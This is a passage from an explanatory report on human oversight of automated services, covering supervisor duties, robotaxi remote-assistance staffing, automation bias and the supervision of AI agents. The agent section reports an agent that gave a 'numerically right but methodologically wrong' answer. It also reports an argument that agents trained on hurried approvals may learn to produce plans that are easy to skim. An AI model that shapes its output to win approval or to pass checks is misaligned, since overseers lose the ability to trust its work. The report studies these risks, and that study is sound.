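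Companies can apply to an interim pilot scheme that draws on older vehicle laws as well as the new permits. Jones Day explains that operators must notify the authorities of a safety incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 30 days. Regulators can suspend or withdraw an operator's permissions.

Uber and the British company Wayve began London's first paid robotaxi rides on 3 September 2026 without using the new permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. When the rides began, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. Fully driverless passenger services had not launched there by October, according to the London Assembly's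 *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

### Assigning the duties in the claims service

The insurer has no such statute to follow, so it must draw up its own list. In the arrangement below, the head of claims is the accountable person, but others own most of the duties.

| Duty | Owner | What the owner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Head of claims | Change the payment caps and the permitted grounds for refusal, and overrule anyone who wants to loosen them |
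| Monitor | Lead supervisor on duty | See payments and refusals by type, and move colleagues on to a problem |
| Stop | Lead supervisor on duty | Pause any type of decision at once, without asking |
| Correct | Complaints manager | Reopen claims in bulk, order payments, and call in extra staff |
| Report | Compliance officer | Get records from the provider, and write to regulators without the head of claims' approval |

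Each owner also needs a deputy with the same powers, because people fall ill and go on holiday. The owners should accept their duties in writing, as nominated individuals must in the British scheme. This gives them a chance to say if they can't do the job with what they have.

The insurer can test the list by working through an afternoon when the software wrongly refuses 400 storm claims. The lead supervisor sees refusals climbing and pauses those for storm damage, while payments continue. The head of claims cannot be reached, so her deputy decides that people will handle storm refusals until the provider has found the fault. The compliance officer tells the regulator, if the rules require it, and asks the provider for its records.

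The complaints manager then has to correct 400 claims. At ten minutes each, that is about 67 hours of work, or a full day for more than eight of the ten supervisors. But those supervisors are now busy with the storm claims that the software no longer handles. The complaints manager can carry out the duty to correct claims only by bringing in other staff and paying for them.

Treescape Technologies' *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* (2026) recommends a similar exercise, in which a company identifies, before switching on an AI agent, who would investigate a failure, who would authorise the remedy and who could suspend the agent. Treescape is promoting its own business, but the exercise takes an afternoon and is hard to object to.

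A company with hundreds of agents first has to find out which ones it has. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and domain experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Some feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down. Nearly all wanted a register listing each agent, its owner and whether it is active. Ten interviews can't show how common ownerless agents are, and both authors work for Credo AI, which has an interest in AI governance. Still, a register seems like the minimum, because a company can't assign duties for an agent it doesn't know about.

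Two defective versions of the insurer's list would look perfectly respectable in a board paper.

In one case, the entry under "correct" says that the provider will fix faults within 24 hours. The provider finds the bad rule, repairs it by the next morning and closes the ticket. Everyone has done what the contract required, but the 400 families still have their refusal letters because nobody had the job of reopening old claims. The word "fix" covered both repairing the software and repairing the harm, and the insurer assigned only the first.

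In the other, every duty has an owner, but the lead supervisor needs the head of claims' permission to pause anything. The company added this condition because a pause creates a backlog, and the head of claims has a target for settling claims quickly. On the afternoon of the storm claims, the supervisor leaves the head of claims two messages and watches the refusals mount up. Anyone who checks the list afterwards will find that stopping the service was the supervisor's duty. The remedy is to let the supervisor pause the service alone and require a more senior person to restart it under their own name. An unnecessary pause would then delay the insurer by an hour or two, which is much less harm than claimants could suffer if the supervisor hesitated.

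### Scapegoats and signatures for hire

Many people distrust the practice of naming someone to answer for a service, because a company can name an employee too junior to change anything, then dismiss them after a scandal and carry on as before. This gives the company an easy way to protect everyone above that employee, whether or not the blame is fair.

The company can also pay someone to sign. Before the American foreclosure scandal of 2010, Jeffrey Stephan of the lender GMAC Mortgage signed around 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, by his own testimony. That allows about a minute for each in a normal working month. In many of them he swore that he had personal knowledge of the facts, which he didn't have. His signature therefore gave the courts no assurance that anyone had checked the file.

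The main reply is that personal risk changes what managers will pay for. A head of claims who could lose 15% of a year's income has a reason to ask for more supervisors, insist on seeing test results and delay a launch. These steps are expensive, and a manager who bears none of the risk may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

Some evidence supports this, though none of it comes from AI. The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new marriage laws protected some bankers' household wealth from creditors. Banks whose managers married after the change, and so had less to lose, took on more debt and suffered greater losses in the depression that followed. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said that the Senior Managers regime had improved individual behaviour. That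 figure is weaker evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and better behaviour may not mean fewer failures.

The risk of personal penalties can also lead managers to spend money on paperwork. A nervous executive may collect letters of assurance from every supplier, much as TSB did before its migration, and feel safer without making anything safer. The fine on Abarca matters partly because the regulator penalised him for relying on SABIS's letter, which gave executives across British banking a reason to pay for checks instead. If regulators had accepted the letter as a defence, those executives would have learned to ask for more letters.

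How well naming works therefore depends largely on whom the company names and what happens when that person refuses to sign. The insurer should choose someone who controls the claims budget, or who can go straight to the board if the budget is too small. When a Qualified Person won't sign, the batch stays in quarantine and the company loses money until it deals with the problem. Likewise, if the head of claims won't sign off a new version of the software, the old version should stay in use, and the chief executive shouldn't be able to get someone else to sign instead.

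## Working out how many supervisors are needed

The insurer has decided who does what in its claims service but still has to work out how many people to have on duty. The number depends on how often the machines need a person, how long each intervention takes, and how long a machine can safely wait for help.

### Fan-out

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed the measure in 2003. In its best-known form, fan-out is the time a machine runs unaided divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If a warehouse robot runs for ten minutes before it gets stuck, and a person takes two minutes to free it, the person can free five others during its next ten-minute run. Including the first robot, the fan-out is six.

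A person with six such robots would have no spare time, and the figure assumes that the robots get stuck one after another at two-minute intervals. In practice, two or three get stuck at once and some have to wait. Missy Cummings is an engineer who has studied how people supervise several drones at once. To account for the delays, she and her colleagues added waiting time to the time for each intervention. If a stuck robot waits one minute on average, the calculation becomes ten divided by three, plus one, or just over four robots. Their waiting time also includes the time the person takes to notice that a robot needs help and to work out what has happened to it.

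Fan-out assumes that the person can ignore a machine until it needs help. Someone who has to watch for trouble can usually handle far fewer machines. Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports estimates ranging from two to twelve automated vehicles or robots per supervisor, partly because most earlier studies mixed watching with intervening. Bogg and Birrell tested watching alone, using simulated vehicles. Their supervisors did best with five vehicles and could cope with up to nine for a short time, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of a bill on driverless cars. Supervisors with only three vehicles tended to micromanage and mistook normal driving for a fault.

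### Remote assistants and remote drivers

California's rules for driverless cars distinguish two jobs with very different staffing needs. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the rules that the state adopted in April, defines a remote assistant as someone who can give a car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage. The assistant can also give the car a new goal or tell it to make a safe stop. A remote driver does some or all of the driving live, including steering and braking, without being in the driver's seat. According to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the final rules require remote drivers to have a dedicated permit, but remote assistants need only a valid driving licence.

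An assistant who spends one minute an hour on each car could in theory support 60 cars. A remote driver who drives each car for 20 minutes an hour could support only three, since nobody can steer two cars at once.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

To judge whether a company has enough assistants, an outsider needs to know how often its cars request help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey put this and other questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. None of the seven disclosed the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation.

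None of these six companies gave a rate. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility replied that its rate keeps changing and that figures from different companies aren't comparable. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Tesla skipped the question and said that answering some of Markey's inquiries would expose trade secrets. Zoox described its system. Motional disclosed how the work had changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do.

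Waymo made the most substantial argument for keeping the figure confidential. It has the figure, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. But it says the raw count reveals little about how well its cars drive, since they ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. That is a fair point about driving, but a city that wants to know whether Waymo has enough staff needs the number of requests that a person has to answer, which Waymo could publish separately.

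Most of the companies said their staff only advise the cars. Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but the company said it had never used the tool outside training.

Some companies did tell Markey how long signals take to travel between a car and its remote assistant. May Mobility put its usual one-way delay at 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. At Motional, signals from the car took 300 milliseconds and signals to it took 80. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines, who make up about half of its agents. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's staff worry that advice could be out of date by the time it arrives. The companies reply that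 the car would reject unsafe advice, although a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

These delays matter much more to a remote driver than to a remote assistant. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. Waymo says its cars get an answer within seconds on average, including the time an agent takes to look at the scene and respond. When no agent is free, the wait can be far longer than any signal delay.

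### Load and waiting times

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time as of 17 February, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer requests and don't continuously monitor the cars.

The first step in judging whether 70 agents are enough is to calculate the load, which is the number of vehicles multiplied by the requests each makes per hour and the hours each request takes. Waymo keeps its request rates private, so the rates and times here are assumptions. If each of the 3,000 vehicles makes one request an hour and each request takes an agent one minute, the load is 3,000 × 1 × 1/60, or 50. On average, 50 of the 70 agents would then be busy and 20 would be free.

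Even so, more than 70 vehicles will occasionally need an agent at the same moment. Agner Krarup Erlang, a mathematician at the Copenhagen Telephone Company, worked out how to calculate such waits for telephone exchanges in 1917, and call centres still use his formula, now known as Erlang C. If A is the load and N is the number of agents, it works like this:

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

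T = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

Chance of having to wait = T/(S + T)

S represents the situations in which at least one agent is free, and T represents those in which every agent is busy. With two agents and a load of one, for example, S is 2 and T is 1, so one request in three has to wait. The average wait for those requests is the time an agent spends on each request divided by N − A. The formula works only if N is greater than A, and it assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate.

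For 3,000 vehicles, 70 agents and one minute per request, it gives these results:

| Requests per vehicle per hour (assumed) | Load | Chance of having to wait | Average wait for those that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 1.2 | 60 | 15% | 6 seconds |
| 1.3 | 65 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| 2 | 100 | The formula no longer applies | The backlog grows |

Waits are rare at low loads but quickly become common as the load approaches 70. At two requests per vehicle per hour, 6,000 requests arrive each hour but the agents can answer only 4,200, so the backlog initially grows by 1,800 an hour. If waiting cars stop and make no further requests, the growth slows as more cars get stuck. The backlog settles with about 900 of the 3,000 cars out of action at any moment, each for about 13 minutes.

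The number of vehicles per agent also doesn't show how a company shares out the work. Waymo's agents draw requests from a common pool. If each agent instead looked after their own 43 cars, the ratio would be the same, but a car whose agent was busy couldn't use another who was free. With each car making one request an hour, about 71% of requests would have to wait, for three and a half minutes on average. Waymo's pool is also less flexible than the formula assumes, because agents may handle only the types of request for which they have passed a test.

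These assumptions could be well off. If each request took 20 seconds, 70 agents could answer 12,600 an hour, or more than four per vehicle. The whole fleet is also unlikely ever to be on the road at once. Waymo's cars drive a little over four million miles a week, or about 1,300 miles each. Assuming an average speed of 16 miles an hour, each car would be moving about half the time, so there would be roughly 21 moving cars per agent.

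Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock requires a much larger workforce. A week has 168 hours, so one desk needs just over four people working 40 hours each. Breaks raise that number. May Mobility's assistants actively work for six hours and 55 minutes of a shift of seven hours and 45 minutes. With similar breaks, 70 desks would need about 330 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

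### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

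Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, though one car may account for several of those stops. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The same staff may have had to handle both the calls and the cars, since the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) describes the hotline as a way to reach a remote assistant. Waymo said at a hearing in March that the surge had delayed its responses to both cars and hotline calls, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

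The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Waymo suspended the service that evening, had its cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. In January a Waymo representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

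Waymo blames the backlog, though some outside experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Cummings told Axios that "this is not an edge case", since California loses power all the time.

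The total work may not have been overwhelming. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute answer, that would have been 117 hours of work, or 100 minutes for 70 agents. But if 1,000 cars ask within the same few minutes, 70 agents with nothing else to do need more than 14 minutes to reach the last one. By then, the first cars may have met another dark signal and rejoined the queue.

The average ratio of agents to cars doesn't predict this, since Waymo could have had the same ratio that Saturday as on the Friday before. Erlang's formula doesn't help either, because it assumes that each car's request is unrelated to the others, and in a blackout the requests all have the same cause.

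### Preparing for many requests at once

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and after the blackout it began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably the cheapest remedy, because fewer requests take fewer people to answer. It also removes a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars' own plans were nearly always right. The thousands of crossings that day should provide some of that evidence.

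A company can also keep staff in reserve. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, brings in more of them, transfers work to another centre, or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reserves must be able to start within minutes, because someone who takes half an hour to log on will miss much of the surge. Cutting the number of available cars works well if demand builds slowly, but does little for cars already stuck at junctions.

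A safe fallback gives the staff more time. If a car can park itself when nobody answers, a 14-minute wait is a nuisance for its passenger but needn't hold up an ambulance. Several companies told Markey that their cars make a safe stop if they lose contact with the assistants. But it is hard to decide what counts as safe. California's draft rules describe the fallback as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car standing in a lane of traffic could arguably meet that description. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. Also, if many cars look for a kerb at the same time, some may not find one.

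Smith, a law professor, also suspects that robotaxi companies are bad at managing queues. When requests exceed capacity, sorting and assigning them poorly can cause much longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking others that evening, so answering requests in order of arrival could have left an agent helping a car that couldn't move until another one did. Agents would do better to start with the cars blocking emergency vehicles or junctions.

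A company can prepare for such a situation by assuming that every car in its largest city sends a request for help within the same five minutes, then calculating how long the last car would wait and where it would be standing. Koopman suggests holding mock disaster drills and inviting city officials.

### Ratios fixed by law

A few rules fix a supervision ratio. In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued guidelines that let fully automated taxis use remote safety staff in approved areas, with at least one person for every three vehicles. The guidelines give no calculation to support that figure. In the United States, the rules for small drones bar a pilot from flying more than one at a time without a waiver. That limit makes sense for a pilot who has to keep a drone in sight and clear of other aircraft, but less sense for a light show, in which hundreds of drones follow a programmed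 routine, and regulators have granted waivers for those. Japan leaves the number to individual permits. In the town of Eiheiji, one person has supervised three small vehicles on the route of a former railway.

California came close to setting a ratio in 2026. The version of Senate Bill 1246 that the state Senate considered in April required one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. A May amendment, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, changed this to one for every five. In June the California Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio, partly because the technology would keep improving. The next version instead required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

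The bill became law on 30 September. The official summary on CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no ratio. From July 2028, manufacturers will need enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, but this won't help much if too few people are there to use it.

The proposed one-to-five ratio was based on Bogg and Birrell's study, in which supervisors watched their vehicles continuously. Waymo's agents don't do that, so the study can't show that 43 vehicles per agent is too many. The committee's argument that the same research found higher numbers safe was also weak, because the study's upper limit was nine vehicles, and only for short surges. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* makes the better objection that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars request help per hour, trip or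 mile.

Still, a fixed ratio would have helped in the blackout. With one assistant for every five cars, San Francisco's 1,000 robotaxis would have had 200 assistants, who could have answered 1,000 one-minute requests in five minutes instead of 14. But at one request per car per hour, each assistant would normally have only five minutes' work an hour, and Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests they wouldn't stay alert for the other 55.

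A limit on waiting times would probably work better than a ratio. Regulators could require a company to answer, say, 99% of requests within 30 seconds, even during a power cut, and let it decide whether to add staff or reduce the number of requests. California already sets a 30-second limit for answering calls from emergency services. To enforce a similar rule for requests from the cars, regulators would need the companies' request and response times, the kind of figures the companies withheld from Markey.

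### The claims service after a storm

An insurer can let work queue overnight, so it doesn't need Erlang's formula to decide how many supervisors to employ. But it has to allow for storms, which, like blackouts, produce many requests with the same cause.

At ten minutes a case, ten supervisors can deal with 480 claims a day. Suppose the software normally passes them 400 a day, but a storm raises the number to 1,200 a day for five working days. By the end of that week, 3,600 claims are waiting. Once the daily number falls back to 400, the supervisors can clear only 80 of the backlog each day, so they need another 45 working days, or nine weeks, to catch up.

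With 12 supervisors, the backlog would peak at 3,120 claims and take less than four weeks to clear. The two extra people would raise the spare capacity on an ordinary day from 80 claims to 176. If the insurer doesn't want to pay for them all year, it could arrange in advance to borrow trained staff from other departments, and give them logins before the storm arrives.

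## Designing the job so that a supervisor can notice and intervene

Having enough supervisors doesn't guarantee that any of them will catch an error. When the insurer's software wrongly refuses 400 storm claims, someone on duty has to notice the refusals, realise that they are wrong and be able to stop them. Whether that happens depends heavily on how the insurer has designed the supervisors' job.

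### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to propose four conditions that a human supervisor must meet to reduce risk. The supervisor must know enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it (epistemic access), be able to change the outcome (causal power), be in control of their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

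A supervisor needs all four. Someone who sees the wrong refusals and badly wants to stop them achieves nothing with a stop button that doesn't work. In the claims service, the conditions might fail, and the insurer might restore them, in these ways:

| Condition | What breaks it | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the relevant facts | Too little time; logs that nobody can interpret; seeing the software's answer before forming a view | A shorter list of cases to review; clear displays; training on real errors; experience of claims work |
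| Power to change the outcome | Overrides that colleagues ignore; letters that go out before anyone can react | Working controls to pause, override and undo |
| Self-control | Exhaustion; hours of watching a screen on which nothing happens | Breaks; varied work; short turns at the screen |
| Fitting intentions | Targets that reward speed; a second role that conflicts with supervision | Separate roles; no penalty for a reasonable pause |

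Sterz and colleagues treat a supervisor's self-control as partly a matter of job design. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, telling that person to concentrate won't help much.

Holding supervisors to account can also backfire. If they have to write a report every time they override the software, they may let a doubtful refusal stand to avoid the paperwork. The insurer could reduce this bias by also asking supervisors to explain a sample of the refusals they accept. Bored supervisors may make the opposite mistake and override sound decisions to feel needed.

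The conditions can affect each other. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, than those with one. These findings concern feelings rather than performance, but they suggest that a supervisor without power may also lose the sense of understanding what is going on. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, argues that satisfying work makes supervisors more likely to have good intentions. It concedes that interface designers can't do much about a supervisor who means harm.

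### Three seconds per claim

The claims service's ten supervisors have 2.9 seconds for each decision. If they ignored the payments and read only the 5,000 refusals, they would have 58 seconds for each. In that time a supervisor could spot an expired policy but could hardly study photographs of a roof.

Real reviews can be even faster. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

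The 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or the work of more than 140 full-time doctors over the same two months.

Cigna refused one patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test. On appeal, a second company doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, although the test itself had found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably took longer than 1.2 seconds, so more time alone doesn't ensure a sensible decision.

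Cigna replied that the process was simple code matching and involved no algorithms or AI. The company said the process covered about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94% of the claims it reviewed. The refusals made up less than 1% of the company's claims and came after treatment, so nobody went without care. Most patients paid nothing extra, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also denied that its medical directors had any incentive to refuse claims.

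This is a reasonable defence of the software, since matching codes is a good job for a computer, but it doesn't explain what the doctor's signature adds. Cigna said that its medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", but it did not dispute the 1.2 seconds in that statement or in the four specific objections it sent to ProPublica after publication. A doctor who signs that quickly has no realistic chance of finding out that the matching rule is wrong, and the signature is unnecessary if the rule is right.

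The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action proceed but dismissed the claims for denial of benefits, while allowing the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August. Under their proposed timetable, they would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can cover a whole class of patients.

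### Attention and automation bias

Supervisors with plenty of time can still miss things. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention comes from work the psychologist Norman Mackworth did for the Royal Air Force in the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals. Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did slightly worse again over the second hour.

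People who have an alarm tend to stop checking for problems themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed this in a 1999 experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that usually, but not always, warned them of events on their instruments. When the aid failed to warn them, they noticed only 59% of the events, whereas students with no aid noticed 97%.

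People also follow wrong advice, though experts do so less often. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the most experienced readers chose the right category 82% of the time and the least experienced 80%. When it was wrong, the most experienced were right only 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%.

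Automation bias is partly a sensible response to a reliable machine. A supervisor who has checked 1,000 refusals and found them all correct has learned that checking is usually a waste of effort. Sterz and colleagues cite the term "learned carelessness" for what can follow. As the software improves, supervisors will find fewer errors and will increasingly need some other reason to keep looking.

### Combining people with AI

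If people are poor at catching a machine's errors, adding a person may not improve the results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). Combining them improved results where people alone outperformed the AI and worsened them where the AI alone did better.

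Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. A company that only compares its staff before and after they get AI could easily miss this, because its staff would have improved.

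Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The finding is exploratory, the studies varied widely, and the participants were working on a task with AI rather than watching a service for errors. Still, the finding gives the insurer a reason not to have staff second-guess the clear-cut refusals that the software handles better than they do. Staff would probably be more useful on disputed roof claims, where they can phone the claimant.

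### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The claims service also depends on its supervisors keeping their knowledge of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined procedures that 19 doctors carried out without the software. The doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

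In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 they still did without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the result.

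A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI. Their rate was 36.3% afterwards, but no clear gain remained once the researchers accounted for which doctors had carried out the procedures.

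The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegians runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish margin runs from an 11% fall to a 47% fall, although the studies counted slightly different things. Neither study can show what happens to a doctor who trains with AI from the start and works with it for twenty years.

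### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make the supervisor's job harder because they do so much between human decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them and keeps asking for permission, so its user starts approving requests without checking them. The user also gets less practice at weighing evidence and solving problems, and so becomes worse at judging the agent's work.

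They add that the agent may get worse too. Tired people approve confident plans that are easy to skim. If the agent's developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, training will reward such plans, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue a position rather than report an experiment, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation. Their evidence on agents includes a finding that experienced programmers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. This shows that people supervise agents carelessly, but not that their skills have declined. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts.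 That makes the supervisor's task harder, but a harder task could also keep a person's skills sharper. Finding out whether supervising agents erodes skills would take a study like the Norwegian one, with agents in place of polyp detectors and a much longer follow-up.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Its answer fell within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the answer would have passed it. When the team examined its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly's speed happened to be close to the average. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but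 methodologically wrong".

It isn't practical for a supervisor to read everything an agent does. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two American presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. A person could answer this question with an atlas, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

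The lead researcher had a better method for another task, classifying the leg movements of a walking fly. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot doesn't show every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixes them up may shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks fine.

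The insurer could build a similar check for storm claims. In districts where the weather service recorded gales, the share of storm claims that the software refuses should stay level or fall, because more of the claims will be genuine. If it rises, the supervisor has good reason to open a few files. A single line on a chart would show the rise more clearly than a scrolling list of refusals.

### The school bus in Austin

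Supervisors can also introduce errors. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US crash investigator, which has not yet determined the cause.

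The car waited while four human drivers passed the bus, so it was more careful than they were until a person's answer led it to move. Waymo's software had also had trouble with school buses, and the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update the month before. But in this case the car would probably have kept waiting if nobody had answered.

A wrong "Yes" would have delayed the car by a minute, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Waymo could require a second assistant to agree before an answer releases a car from a precaution like this one. If each assistant were wrong once in 1,000 times, and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong once in a million. The gain would be smaller in practice, because both would be looking at the same picture and would tend to make the same mistakes. The second check still seems worth a wait of a few seconds beside a school bus.

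The EU's Machinery Regulation, which starts to apply in January 2027, sets rules for supervising mobile machines that work without an operator's constant involvement, such as driverless forklifts. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information from it remotely. The supervisor can use this function only to start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when they can see the area where it moves, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangers that need their intervention, and it must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

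Under these rules, a forklift supervisor has no button for telling the machine to ignore an obstacle. The rules deal well with the information supervisors need and the power they have. But like Article 14 of the AI Act, they set requirements for a product, so they can't ensure that the supervisor is awake.

### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 remedies, mostly as proposals. Researchers have tested several of these or similar ones, but usually in other settings, so the insurer would still have to measure whether they help its own supervisors catch more errors.

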